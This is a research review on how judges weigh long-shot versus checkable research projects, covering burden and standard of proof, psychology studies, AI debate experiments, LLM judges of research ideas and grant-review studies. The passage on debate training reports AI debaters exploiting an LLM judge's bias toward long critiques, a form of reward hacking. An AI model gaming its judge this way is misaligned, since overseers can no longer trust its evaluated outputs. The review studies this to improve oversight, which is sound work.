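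Sometimes the argument is acceptable only because of who has the burden of proof. In another of Walton's examples, a customer says a dry cleaner lost her dress, but she has no receipt and the shop has no record of it. She loses because she had to prove that she left the dress there. That settles who pays, but not how likely it is that she left it.

In *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (2004), Oaksford and Hahn use probability to argue that some arguments from ignorance are legitimate and that the textbook examples are merely weak. In *The rationality of informal argumentation* (2007), they argue that the strength of other supposed fallacies also depends on their content. Applied to Bob's case, Bayes' rule implies that missing evidence counts heavily against a claim if the evidence would probably have turned up had the claim been true, and counts for nothing if no one would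 have found it either way.

Suppose the judge starts with a probability of one half that the material conducts. Let t be the chance that the judge would already have seen evidence of this if it were true, and assume that nobody could produce such evidence if it were false. After seeing no evidence, the judge should lower the probability to (1 − t) ÷ (2 − t). If the other four conditions still have even chances, the value of the long shot is 25 times that probability.

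| Chance that good news would have reached the judge (t) | Probability that the material conducts | Expected value of the long shot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 12.5 |
| 20% | 44% | 11.1 |
| 24% | 43% | 10.8 |
| 50% | 33% | 8.3 |
| 90% | 9% | 2.3 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

Alice's project stays ahead as long as t is below about 24%. If nobody has tried to make the material, t is zero and the missing evidence shouldn't count against her. If ten good labs have tried, t may be close to 100%, and she should lose. So Bob's objection depends on a factual claim about how hard people have tried to make it, and Alice can reasonably ask him to support that claim.

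The debaters may not know whether anyone has already tested the idea. A lab could have made the material, found that it didn't conduct, and never mentioned it. But the judge can often make a rough guess. An idea that any chemist could have tested cheaply for the last thirty years deserves more suspicion than one that needs an instrument that came on the market last spring. Missing evidence is therefore the weakest objection to the newest ideas, even though they have the least evidence.

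### When silence gives a debater away

The evidence may also be missing because a debater is hiding it. Suppose everyone knows that Alice has tested a sample and has a conductivity score from 1 to 10. If she scored 10, she will say so. If she says nothing, the judge can rule out 10, so if she scored 9, she should reveal that too, to avoid looking worse than she is. The judge can then rule out 9, and the same reasoning applies to each lower score until silence implies a score of 1. Economists call this unravelling.

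Unravelling also works between opponents. Demougin and Fluet (2007), in *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives*, summarize an argument by Milgrom and Roberts that if both sides are known to have all the evidence, and it is easy to present, one of them will always want to show it, because whatever hurts one side helps the other.

Shin (1994), in *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion*, found that the unravelling argument "has no force" when the arbitrator can't verify how much the parties know. Alice may be silent because her test went badly, or because she never ran one. If she had a 50% chance of having run it, her silence lowers the probability that the material conducts from one half to one third, as in the table, rather than to zero. Shin showed that the arbitrator can still follow a fairly simple decision rule, adjusted for how well informed the parties are likely to be.

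Bob's silence matters too, since he would show any test in which the material failed. Let a be the chance that Alice has a decisive test result if the material conducts, and b the chance that Bob has one if it doesn't. If neither shows a result, a judge who started at one half should put the probability that the material conducts at (1 − a) ÷ ((1 − a) + (1 − b)). This is still one half if a and b are equal. It falls to one third if a is 80% and b is 60%, and rises to two thirds if those figures are swapped.

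Demougin and Fluet find the same pattern in a model of negligence cases. In their example, the plaintiff presents evidence that is 1.7 times as likely if the defendant was careless as if the defendant was careful. More evidence may exist, but neither side has presented it. If the plaintiff had an 80% chance of holding it and the defendant 60%, the ratio drops from 1.7 to 0.95 and the plaintiff should lose, because a plaintiff with a good case would probably have shown more. If the chances are reversed, the ratio rises to 3.1.

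### Which side should have the burden?

*Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) compares an adversarial procedure, in which an arbitrator listens to two opposing parties, with an inquisitorial one, in which the arbitrator investigates alone. Shin found that the adversarial procedure is better even if the arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as the parties. He attributes this to the burden of proof, because an arbitrator who allocates it well can learn something even from a contest that looks inconclusive. A working-paper version (Shin, 1996) describes the advantage as increasing returns, meaning that each improvement in a party's information is worth more than the last, which isn't true of improvements in the arbitrator's information.

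This argument for having debates depends on putting the burden of proof on the right side. In Demougin and Fluet's model, the burden tends to fall on the party more likely to have the missing evidence. That would put it on Alice for anything she has already tried, since she knows far more than Bob about what has happened in her lab. But neither of them knows whether a material that nobody has made will conduct. For that question, a and b are both zero, so the judge can learn nothing from Alice's lack of proof.

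Dare and Kingsbury allow a few unequal burdens of proof in the search for truth, and their two examples fit the battery debate well. Taxpayers have to prove their income because they hold the records. A person buying a used car has to look for faults, even though the seller knows the car better, because the seller has a reason to hide them and the buyer has a reason to find them. Alice is like the taxpayer because she holds the records of her past experiments, so the funder can fairly ask for all of them, including the failures. Bob is like the buyer because he wants to find a flaw, so he can be expected to name one and give some reason to believe it exists.

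Hay and Spier offer another test, based on cost. They say a court should put the burden of proof on the plaintiff if the chance that the claim is true, multiplied by the plaintiff's cost of proving it, is less than the chance that it is false, multiplied by the defendant's cost of disproving it. Under this test, someone who makes an unlikely claim should usually have to prove it. With a 1 in 32 chance of success, Alice would have the burden unless proving her case cost at least 31 times as much as disproving it.

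But this works only because both parties in the model already know what the evidence contains. A plaintiff with a false claim knows it's false and spends nothing trying to prove it. Alice can't find out whether her battery works without spending the 8 units she is asking for, so a funder who asks for proof of success before awarding the grant is asking her to finish the project first. If 32 researchers like her had to prove their ideas first, all 32 would have to spend the money, and about 31 of them would end up without proof.

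A badly placed burden can also be hard to notice. Demougin and Fluet show that when both parties are likely to be well informed and evidence is costly to present, a court may settle into either of two stable habits. If Bob wins whenever nobody produces a test, he has no reason to pay for one. The judge then learns nothing from his silence and has no reason to stop ruling in his favor. If Bob had the burden, he would present any result that was bad for Alice, so his silence would count in her favor. A field that always rules against untested ideas could therefore keep doing so without learning whether it should.

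A research judge should take from this model only the reasoning about who is likely to know what. Demougin and Fluet want courts to encourage people to take care, so they have the court start from even odds, whatever it knows about how often people are careless. A research judge needs to use the base rate instead. If a funder gave every proposal even odds of success, Alice's battery would have an expected value of 200.

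### A standard of proof for a bet

The standard of proof can decide the case even if the burden of proof is assigned correctly. The long shot has a 3.1% chance of success, so a judge who asks whether it is more likely than not to work will reject it, whether the payoff is 400, 4,000 or 4 million. At a payoff of 400, a project that just met a 50% standard would have an expected value of 200, more than 18 times that of Bob's project.

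The right threshold depends on the payoffs. For a payoff of 400 against Bob's 10.8, the threshold is 10.8 ÷ 400, or 2.7%, so Alice's 3.1% is just enough.

Comparing the two possible mistakes gives the same answer. If the alternative is Bob's project, backing a battery that fails gives up his 10.8, while passing over one that would have worked gives up 389.2, about as much as backing 36 failures.

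Criminal courts have a high standard for the same reason. Dare and Kingsbury quote the saying that it is better for a hundred guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to go to jail. Taken literally, this means convicting only when the probability of guilt is above 100 ÷ 101, or about 99%. Standards of 99% and 2.7% can both be right because the relative harm of the two kinds of mistake differs so much between the cases.

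The threshold also matters less in some arguments than in others. In *The burden of proof and its role in argumentation*, Hahn and Oaksford (2007) point out that a court has to make a practical decision, whereas people in a critical discussion often just want to raise or lower someone's confidence in a claim. That confidence may not need to pass any particular level. A research debate has to end in a decision, but the judge can make it by comparing two expected values, without declaring that either advocate has proved anything.

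The judge has to ask which project has the higher expected value. Applying the ordinary standard to a different question, whether the battery's chance of success is more likely than not to be above 2.7%, is better but can still go wrong. Suppose the judge thinks there is a 60% chance that the battery is impossible and a 40% chance that it has a 7.8% chance of working. The average is still about 3.1%, so the battery is still worth 12.5. But the judge turns it down because its chance is probably below 2.7%.

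Scoring debaters by how much they change the judge's mind doesn't solve the problem either. Walton describes a Canadian television program, *The Great Debate*, in which the audience voted before and after the argument and the speaker who gained the most votes won. This rule doesn't penalize Alice for starting with an unpopular idea, but she can still lose after making the more valuable argument. Suppose she raises the judge's estimate for her battery from 1% to 3.1%, while Bob raises his from 80% to 90%. Bob wins by 10 points to about 2, but Alice has raised the expected value of her project from 4 to 12.5, and Bob has raised his only from 9.6 to 10.8. A rule that counts percentage points will undervalue any argument about a small chance of a large payoff.

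### When judges multiply

In competitive policy debate between American school or university teams, one team proposes a change in government policy and the other opposes it. The proposing team traditionally has the burden of proof. But many judges compare the two sides by multiplying how good or bad each claimed outcome would be by how likely it is, so teams have learned to argue that ordinary policies will lead to nuclear war or human extinction.

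Suppose a team proposes a health program that will certainly save 1,000 lives. Its opponents say the program will widen the deficit, which will weaken the currency, which will start a trade dispute, which will become a war, which will become a nuclear war that kills all 8 billion people. If each of these five steps has a 1 in 10 chance, the whole chain has a 1 in 100,000 chance, and the expected loss is 80,000 lives. Even if the first team persuades the judge to halve all five probabilities, the health program still loses, because the expected loss is 2,500 lives and the program saves only 1,000.

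This claim is conjunctive, like Alice's, and nobody can check it. It still wins because asking for evidence only lowers its probability, and the debater chose an outcome so large that the lower probability hardly matters. Alice would win the battery debate the same way if she said her project was worth 400,000 instead of 400, because she would then need only a 0.0027% chance of success. The bias toward checkable projects can therefore become a bias against them if the judge multiplies probability by value without questioning inflated promises.

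Debating rules can make this worse. Under the Auckland Debating Association guidelines that Dare and Kingsbury quote, an argument, "however weak, stands until it is rebutted", and the judge can't penalize an error that the other team missed. A team with too little time to answer a far-fetched story would have to accept it.

Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz (2016), in *Adversarial Decision-Making*, model lawsuits over damages and reach a related result. Each side offers an interpretation of the same evidence and a matching sum of damages, and the court picks the interpretation that seems to fit better. Both sides would offer the best-supported interpretation if the court never made mistakes, but when it sometimes does, each side does better by exaggerating somewhat, trading a lower chance of winning for a larger prize. The court's decisions then favor the side with the less likely and more extreme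 interpretation. This bias shrinks as the evidence grows or the court gets better at telling the interpretations apart, so it should be worst where evidence is scarce, as it is for a long shot.

It is unclear how often policy debate judges base their votes on remote catastrophes. Critics usually complain that debaters invent the probabilities, that they can connect almost any policy to a nuclear war, and that a policy's likely effects get too little attention. Some judges respond by treating very small risks as zero. A 1% cutoff would exclude the nuclear war but keep Alice's battery, while a 5% cutoff would exclude both.

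## Do judges reward concrete predictions?

A judge can know the right standard of proof and still be influenced by how an advocate words a claim. Bob says his additive worked in nine out of ten cells and that the next test will take six months. Alice says her battery has about a 3% chance of being worth a great deal, many years from now. Bob's statement is more concrete because it names particular things that happened. It is also more precise, and the judge can check it sooner. These properties often occur together, but psychologists have mostly studied them separately. The evidence is stronger for some than for others.

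### Concrete wording

*Truth From Language and Truth From Fit* (Hansen and Wänke, 2010) reported that people rate concretely worded trivia statements as more likely to be true than abstractly worded ones. If wording alone has this effect, Bob gains some credibility just by talking about cells and lab records while Alice talks about potential.

The finding hasn't held up well. *The Effect of Concrete Wording on Truth Judgements* (Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons, 2019) reports two large preregistered attempts to replicate the first of the original experiments. In one of them, concrete wording raised truth ratings by 0.08 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.18. If the differences between people follow a bell curve, this means that about 53 people in 100 lean toward the concrete version, compared with 50 if wording made no difference. Even the top of the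 interval implies only 57. Henderson and colleagues concluded that their results as a whole were inconsistent with the original ones. Concrete wording alone is therefore a poor explanation for any advantage Bob has.

### Precise estimates

There is better evidence that people like precise estimates. Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, ran three studies in which participants ranked estimates in order of preference. In one, respondents saw two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987, "140–150" and "50–300". The researchers told them that the correct answer was 159 and asked which estimate was better. Yaniv and Foster (1997) report in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* that 90% chose the narrow range, even though only the wide one contained the correct answer.

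They explain this as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. They measure error as (t − m) ÷ g, where t is the true answer, m is the middle of the range and g is its width. When the true answer is 159, the range 120–140 has an error of about 1.5, because its midpoint is 29 too low and it is 20 wide. The range 130–132 has an error of 14, because its midpoint is 28 too low and it is only 2 wide. Widening a range reduces this error but gives the listener less information, and people seem to want both accuracy and informativeness.

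The respondents' choice of the narrow range is defensible. The midpoint of "140–150" is 145, which is 14 away from the truth, while the midpoint of "50–300" is 175, which is 16 away. Anyone who had to act on a single number would have done slightly better with the narrow range. Matthew Mandelkern and a co-author argue that people who answer under uncertainty often try to be informative as well as right, and that critics are too quick to call this overconfidence. For example, if someone asks who will win the Republican nomination, "Trump or DeSantis" is more likely to be correct than "Trump", but it is less informative.

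A narrow range can also suggest that the speaker knows more. In the 1997 experiments, people answered 42 general-knowledge questions, and the width of a person's ranges correlated with the size of their errors, with average correlations between 0.71 and 0.82. Part of this may be because questions with large answers produce both wide ranges and large errors. The ranges were also much too narrow to take literally. When Yaniv and Foster asked 43 people for ranges they were 95% sure of, the ranges contained the right answer only 43% of the time. The median person would have needed ranges 17 times as wide to be right as often as they claimed.

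Uncertainty about a project's payoff, like uncertainty about its chance of success, doesn't necessarily lower its expected value. If Alice says her battery would be worth between 100 and 700, with every value equally likely, the average is 400, the same as if she were certain it would be worth 400, so a judge who marks her down for the width of the range is making a mistake.

But Alice can avoid the penalty by leaving out the range and saying 400. Yaniv and Foster point out that listeners can reward an estimate for being informative as soon as they hear it, but can reward it for accuracy only when the answer arrives. Bob's answer is six months away and Alice's may be ten years away, so she risks less by claiming precision she doesn't have. A preference for precision therefore hurts an honest advocate of a long shot and may help a dishonest one. It also differs from a preference for checkable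 claims, since a forecast of the 2045 battery market to the nearest million is very precise, but nobody can check it for two decades.

In these studies, Yaniv and Foster asked people which estimate they thought was better. They didn't ask what people believed or what they would pay for, so they didn't test whether the results apply to funding.

### Vivid detail

The conjunction fallacy also works in Alice's favor. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described how people judge a combination of events to be likelier than one of those events by itself. In their best-known example, Linda is an outspoken woman who cares about discrimination. Many people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. The combination can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. But the extra detail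 makes the description fit Linda better, and people seem to judge its probability by that fit.

Alice can use the same effect. She could describe how the material forms in a sealed furnace, how a thin coating protects it, and how a carmaker licenses the finished cell for its trucks. Each detail makes the story less probable, but the judge may find it more believable. In the theoretical models of AI debate, by contrast, an added condition only makes her claim harder to defend.

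Bob's natural reply is to ask about the furnace, the coating and the carmaker separately, which should remind the judge that each could fail. So detail probably helps Alice when the discussion is mostly about her story as a whole, as in an unopposed pitch to an investor, and hurts her when it is mostly about the parts, as is likely in a debate with Bob.

### Debates with evidence the judge can trust

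The experiments on AI debate come closer to Alice and Bob's situation, since the judges heard two sides. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues had people debate questions about science fiction stories that the judge hadn't read. Each debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations from the story. The software highlighted these quotations, so the judge knew they were genuine but had only the debater's word for the rest.

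Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of the debates and 74% of the consultancies. The amount of quoted evidence doesn't explain this difference, because consultants quoted about 402 new characters per round and the two debaters together quoted about 362. A dishonest consultant could quote a lot and still leave out the passage that mattered. Michael and colleagues suggest that debaters could quote less because the judge gave some credit to any claim that the opponent failed to refute.

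Alice can't expect much of this credit, because Bob, unlike a debater who has read the whole story, doesn't know the answer.

Quotations still mattered to the outcome. In about 11 of the 24 debates that judges got wrong (46%), the honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story, though the percentage is rough with so few debates. Only one of those errors involved an answer that required a large inference beyond the text. This doesn't show that judges handle such inferences well, because Michael and colleagues chose questions on which every reader with unlimited time had agreed, whereas people in a dispute over a research direction still disagree after reading everything.

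The debaters in those experiments were people, most of them from a university debate team. When Michael and colleagues used GPT-4 instead, then a leading model, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much as the human debaters and often repeated quotations.

More recent work suggests that people can benefit from debates without quoted evidence. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate*, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over facts about science and technology, such as what US policy toward supersonic aircraft was in the 1970s. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Human judges chose the correct statement 41.3% of the time before reading the debate and 57.6% afterwards. Hearing from a single expert made no significant difference. The improvement is encouraging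 for Alice, who has more arguments than records to support her. But 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and the judges could have looked up the answer to any of these questions in a library.

### When the judge is an AI model

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores or compares answers, arguments or research ideas. In the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0% with debate, though this drop could be due to chance.

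*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* gives a plausible reason for such differences. One model proposed an answer to a programming or logic problem, a second model criticized it, and a weaker third model judged whether the answer was correct. In three of the five combinations of models, the critic raised the judge's score, which weights recognizing right and wrong answers equally, by 7 to 16 points. In these cases the critic gave the judge something to check, such as an input on which the proposed program would fail. The judge accepted fewer wrong answers, with almost no increase in the number of right answers it rejected.

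In the other two combinations, the critic made no difference. Once a critic had spoken, the judges did much less checking of their own and treated its objection as an opinion to summarize. This could explain why the critic didn't help. If so, debate might also fail when Bob objects that the material may not conduct, because the judge has no program to run and only an opinion to go on. But in those two combinations the critic was also no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, so its opinion may not have been useful anyway. Five combinations aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

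LLM judges can also favor the critic for reasons unrelated to evidence. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained an AI model to debate math problems against itself, with one side proposing a solution and the other criticizing it. Without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every time, because the judge was biased toward long answers. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this, and the judge then stayed reliable through much more of the training than when it read only one side. Kenton and colleagues warn that without a restriction like this, debate training will probably teach debaters to exploit the judge.

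A proposal with five uncertain conditions would give a critic plenty to write about. Word limits would reduce that advantage, but Kenton and colleagues note that such limits also keep a critic from making a sufficiently nuanced point. Alice might have the same difficulty, since "it has a 3% chance and is still the better bet" takes longer to explain than "nobody has ever made it work". Kenton and colleagues name open-ended research as one of the tasks that need this kind of training, but they tested it only where an answer key could show when the judge was wrong.

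A few experiments have used questions with no answer key. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) had four AI models debate 145 scenarios and questions, most of them moral dilemmas, before an LLM judge. When debaters took turns, the one who spoke second had a significant advantage. Models were also more persuasive when arguing for views they had already said they believed, although another LLM rated their arguments for the opposite view as better written. Without right answers, the experiment couldn't establish whether these effects made the judge's decisions worse. But it showed that speaking order can affect the verdict when nothing else settles the question. A funder could remove this advantage fairly easily by having both sides submit their arguments at the same time.

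### LLM judges of research ideas

Developers already use LLM judges to rank research ideas outside debates. If these judges preferred safe, checkable ideas, they should rate those ideas higher, but the clearest result so far seems to show the opposite.

Jiang (2026), in *HINDSIGHT*, had an AI model write 200 research ideas on ten topics in AI. For half of them the model could look up papers from before June 2023, and for the rest it had only the name of the topic. A second model, Qwen3-32B, rated every idea from 1 to 10 on several criteria. Jiang then compared each idea with 27,589 papers that came out between June 2023 and December 2025. If software found no sufficiently similar paper, the idea scored zero. Otherwise it received the score of its best match, which was

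0.6 × c + 0.4 × v,

where c is the paper's citation count, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and v is 1 if a leading conference published it and 0 if not.

The LLM judge rated the two sets of ideas almost equally, at 7.44 and 7.40 overall. By Jiang's measure, the ideas based on earlier papers scored 2.5 times as high on average. Within that set, the ideas the LLM judge rated as more novel tended to score lower. The table gives the rank correlation between each rating and the score from later papers, where 1 means the rankings are identical and −1 means they are reversed.

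| What the LLM judge rated | Correlation with the later score | Probability of a result this strong by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −0.29 | 0.3% |
| Expected impact | −0.23 | 2.5% |
| Feasibility | +0.25 | 1.2% |
| Overall quality | −0.08 | 46% |

Jiang concludes that LLM judges reward ambitiously framed ideas over ideas that anticipate real research. One idea, a game-theoretic framework for aligning systems of many AI agents, received 8 out of 10 and matched no later paper. A more technical plan for making image generators more efficient received 7.33 and resembled a paper that was later cited 53 times. If LLM judges generally share this preference, Alice's grand claims should do well.

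The result is weaker than it sounds. The correlation of −0.29 comes from the 100 ideas based on earlier papers, and none of the correlations for the other 100 were statistically significant. A funder would presumably go by the overall rating, which had almost no relation to the later score. The study used only one LLM judge. The model that wrote the ideas was trained on text from up to December 2023, six months after the cutoff, so some of the research it seemed to anticipate may have been in its training data.

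Jiang acknowledges that the measure may undervalue revolutionary ideas, because it rewards resemblance to other people's published work, and calls this an acceptable trade-off. It is a serious problem for judging long shots, because an idea that nobody pursued within 30 months scores zero even if it would have succeeded. The more unusual an idea is, the less likely it is that any later paper resembles it, so even a perfect judge of novelty could give ratings that correlate negatively with the measure's scores. The measure also depends less on impact than its formula suggests. The median score for ideas based on earlier papers was 0.403, the score an idea gets for resembling a leading-conference paper with about half a percent of the citations of the most cited paper in the collection. Jiang has shown that an LLM judge's novelty ratings poorly predict what researchers will soon publish, but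 a long shot can be worth funding even if nobody else is about to try it.

LLM judges also disagree with experts about what counts as novel. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) reconstructed the research questions behind recent computer science papers and had AI models propose questions from the same background reading. In 50 cases, two human experts and two LLM judges assessed whether the paper's own question or the best of five from GPT-5.5 was less obvious.

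| Judge | Preferred the authors' question | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 78% | 14% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 82% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18% | 52% | 30% |

The scoring partly explains the LLM judges' preference. Each judge rated all five of GPT-5.5's questions alongside the authors' one, and GPT-5.5 won if any of its five scored higher than the authors' question. A judge that ranked the six questions at random, with no ties, would have picked GPT-5.5 five times out of six, or 83% of the time. Gemini's 82% therefore doesn't prove that it favored the generated questions, but it does suggest that Gemini didn't detect the qualities the experts saw in the authors' questions. The experts' preference is harder to attribute to the scoring, because they compared the authors' question with only one other.

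The experts complained that many generated questions were narrow and too close to the background papers. When Sinhahajari and colleagues asked Gemini to rate narrowness on a scale from 0 (broad) to 3 (narrow), even the broadest of GPT-5.5's five questions averaged 1.35, compared with 0.47 for the authors' questions. The LLM judge could recognize narrowness but didn't count it against a question's novelty unless asked. Narrow questions about one dataset or one method are probably quicker to check than broad ones. If so, the judge's failure to penalize narrowness would help checkable projects, whereas the failing Jiang describes would help long shots.

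The scoring format also affected the results. Both LLM judges rated GPT-5.5 above the authors in 27% of cases when they scored each question separately, and in 49% when they saw the questions side by side. Debates also present proposals side by side, as do some systems that rank research ideas, such as Google's Co-Scientist. How a judge scores proposals one at a time may therefore be a poor guide to how it compares them in a debate or ranking.

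A third group found that LLM judges avoid extreme ratings. In *Think-Probe-Respond*, Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026) asked six leading models to rate the novelty of research ideas from a collection of 1,381 that people had rated from 1 to 5. The models mostly answered with 3 or 4, and five of the six scored zero at identifying ideas that people had placed in either the highest or the lowest class. Yet the models' written reasons overlapped heavily with those of the human experts.

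Schopf and colleagues think the models can detect novelty better than their ratings suggest. They trained a simple classifier on the internal states of various open models, taken just before the models answered, and the classifier beat the best competing method by 22% on average. Its top score was still only about 25 out of 100, so the internal states held some extra information but not much.

If an LLM judge gives almost everything a 3 or a 4 for novelty, the most original proposals get too little credit for it and the least original get too much. Other criteria then decide the ranking, and if the judge uses the full scale for feasibility, Bob's project will rank higher. This could explain the bias against long shots, though nobody in these studies followed the ratings through to a funding decision. The explanation also has to be weighed against SoundnessBench's finding that LLM judges were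 too optimistic about research proposals in general.

None of these researchers varied how cautiously a proposal was worded while keeping its content the same. Their results therefore don't show whether an LLM judge would mark Alice down for saying "1 in 32" when a bolder advocate would have said "a real chance".

### Which preferences could tilt a debate?

None of the experiments described here compared a checkable project with a long shot, and nearly all of the debates were about questions whose answers the experimenters already knew. It is well established that people like narrow estimates and that added detail can make a story seem more likely, and Kenton and colleagues have good evidence that at least one LLM judge favored long critiques. But it is still a conjecture that judges give too much weight to how soon a project's results will arrive.

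Some of the established preferences may also matter less in a debate than elsewhere, because two equally skilled debaters can both exploit them. Alice can give precise figures, tell a vivid story and write as much as Bob does, but she can't match his lab records, however skilled she is. The preference for evidence the judge can check is therefore the most likely to give Bob a lasting advantage. In experiments with known answers, judges who checked the evidence usually made better decisions.

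The preference becomes a bias if the judge counts the same evidence twice. Bob's nine successes out of ten are the reason for giving his project a 0.9 chance of success, so its expected value of 10.8 already reflects them. A judge who accepts that figure and then gives Bob extra credit for having records overvalues his project.

Researchers could test for this by giving two groups of judges the same pair of projects, with the same probabilities, costs and payoffs. They would tell one group that Bob's results will be known in six months, and the other that they will be known in ten years. Early results can be useful because they let a funder change course, so the researchers would also have to tell both groups that the payoff comes at the same time either way and that nobody can act on the results before then. An unbiased judge in either group should switch to the long shot once its payoff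 passes about 346. If the six-month group switched only at 450 and the ten-year group at 350, the six-month group would be demanding about 3 units more in expected value, which would measure how much the judges valued being able to check soon.

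## What happens when experts review novel research proposals?

Grant review comes closest to a real test of how criticism affects speculative research, because agencies ask experts to score proposals for work nobody has done yet, and funding depends on the scores.

Grant review differs from a debate between Alice and Bob. Reviewers don't represent opposing sides, and nobody rewards them for winning. Alice usually can't answer their criticisms before they settle on a score. Other reviewers score Bob's project separately, so nobody argues that his is better than hers. Grant review can therefore show how experts react to novel ideas and to each other's doubts, but not how much damage a skilled opponent could do.

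### Do doubts count for more than enthusiasm?

*Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in two grant competitions at a large US medical school. One competition asked for computational approaches to health problems and gave 12 awards of $500 or $1,000. The other asked for research on the microbiome, the microbes that live in the body, and gave five awards of up to $50,000. In total, 369 reviewers assessed 97 proposals, for 761 reviewer-proposal pairs.

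Each reviewer read a proposal without knowing who wrote it and gave it an overall score, out of 8 in the computing competition and out of 9 in the microbiome one. Most reviewers then saw a range of scores, such as 2–5, supposedly from other experts. Lane and colleagues had invented these scores, randomly making them higher or lower than the reviewer's own as far as the scale allowed. The reviewers could then revise their scores. A small control group saw only their own scores again, and none of them made any changes.

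Reviewers who saw lower scores cut their own by 0.76 points relative to reviewers who saw similar scores, while those who saw higher scores raised theirs by only 0.45. But this comparison mixes different kinds of reviewers, because those who had given very high scores could see only similar or lower ones, and those who had given very low scores could see only similar or higher ones. Lane and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with initial scores near the middle of the scale, which could move either way.

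| Comparison | After seeing lower scores | After seeing higher scores |
|---|---|---|
| All initial scores | −0.76 | +0.45 |
| Middle scores only | −0.63 | +0.56 |
| Middle scores, same reviewer on different proposals | −0.91 | +0.51 |

The difference between the two reactions shrinks to 0.06 points when only middle scores are included, which could easily be due to chance. It grows again when each reviewer's reactions are compared across several proposals, though fewer reviewers had assessed more than one. The direction is the same each time, but the size is uncertain.

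In the microbiome competition, Lane and colleagues also asked reviewers to explain their decisions. When reviewers had seen scores lower than their own, 85% of their comments discussed the merits of the proposal, such as its methods or likely impact, compared with 74% when the scores were higher and 62% when they were similar. One reviewer who had given a proposal a 5 lowered it to 3 after seeing scores of 1–3, explaining that the applicants hadn't said how they would control for another factor that affects gut microbes. Another who had given a 2 kept that score after seeing scores of 4–6, and wrote only "My score is not influenced by other reviewers' evaluation."

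Lane and colleagues conclude that reviewers who see low scores look for weaknesses they had missed. The reviewers' comments fit this, but they wrote them while deciding whether to change their scores, so some may have lowered the score first and found a reason afterwards. Either way, seeing only a number was enough to make reviewers raise new objections. Bob would also give the judge reasons for his low opinion, which might have a larger effect, but Alice could reply to them.

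Reviewers may have good reason to take low scores seriously, since a project like Alice's fails if any one condition fails, and the low scorer may know of one that does. But they are making a mistake if the low score reflects only the 1 in 32 odds that Alice has already stated.

Lane and colleagues also suggest that scientists look for faults in proposals out of a habit formed by judging finished papers. Finding faults is the most helpful thing a reviewer can do for a finished paper, because its strengths are mostly visible. But nobody yet knows the full strengths of a proposal, so a reviewer who looks mainly for faults may miss what makes it worth funding.

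This bias can change which proposals win because it mainly hurts those that divide reviewers. Suppose one reviewer gives Alice's proposal an 8 and another gives it a 2, while both give Bob's a 5. If the reviewers see each other's scores and react as the full sample did, Alice's average falls from 5 to about 4.85 and Bob's stays at 5. With the figures for middle scores only, Alice's average falls by just 0.03 points. Even that could decide a close contest, but it is a small penalty.

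Lane and colleagues report larger effects on which proposals would have won. In the 160 cases where the invented scores happened to match what other reviewers really thought, reviewers lowered their scores 40 times and raised them 14 times, and four in ten of the winning proposals would have lost. But these cases cover 72 proposals, or about two reviewers each, and rankings based on so few scores change easily. The change of winners also doesn't show that the new winners were safer projects, because Lane and colleagues didn't measure how risky the proposals were or track how they turned out.

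### What novelty costs

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues measured novelty directly in their medical school experiments. They recruited 142 faculty members to review 150 proposals for research on a hormone-related disease. Each reviewer rated the likely impact of 15 randomly chosen proposals on a scale of 1 to 10, for a total of 2,130 scores. The reviewers had an average of 101 publications each and didn't know who had written the proposals.

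To measure novelty, the researchers hired a librarian to label each proposal with standard medical keywords, about 12 on average. They checked every pair of keywords against a database of more than 20 million papers. A proposal's novelty was the fraction of its pairs that appeared in none of those papers. A proposal with 12 keywords has 66 pairs, so if 11 of them were new, its novelty would be 11 ÷ 66, or about 0.17.

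In the working paper *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2012) found that a one-standard-deviation increase in novelty lowered a proposal's score by 0.24 points. On average, this moved the proposal down about 7 places out of 150, or 4.5 percentile points.

The penalty is small compared with the disagreement among reviewers. After adjusting for differences between proposals and in reviewers' harshness, scores still had a standard deviation of 1.7 points. Chance differences in who reviews a proposal typically shift its average score by about 0.45 points with 14 reviewers and about 1 point with three. Unlike this chance variation, which helps some novel proposals and hurts others, the penalty lowers the scores of all of them.

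Most of the penalty for novelty seems to have come from something other than doubts that the projects would work. Reviewers had also rated each proposal's feasibility from 1 to 10, and controlling for those ratings removed only 23% of the penalty. Doubts about feasibility could account for a larger share if a single rating captures them poorly.

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports a revised analysis in which the penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth of proposals. At low levels of novelty, slightly more novelty raised scores. Bob's plan to try a known additive in a new type of cell might therefore score higher for its novelty, while Alice's unbuilt chemistry would probably be novel enough to be penalized.

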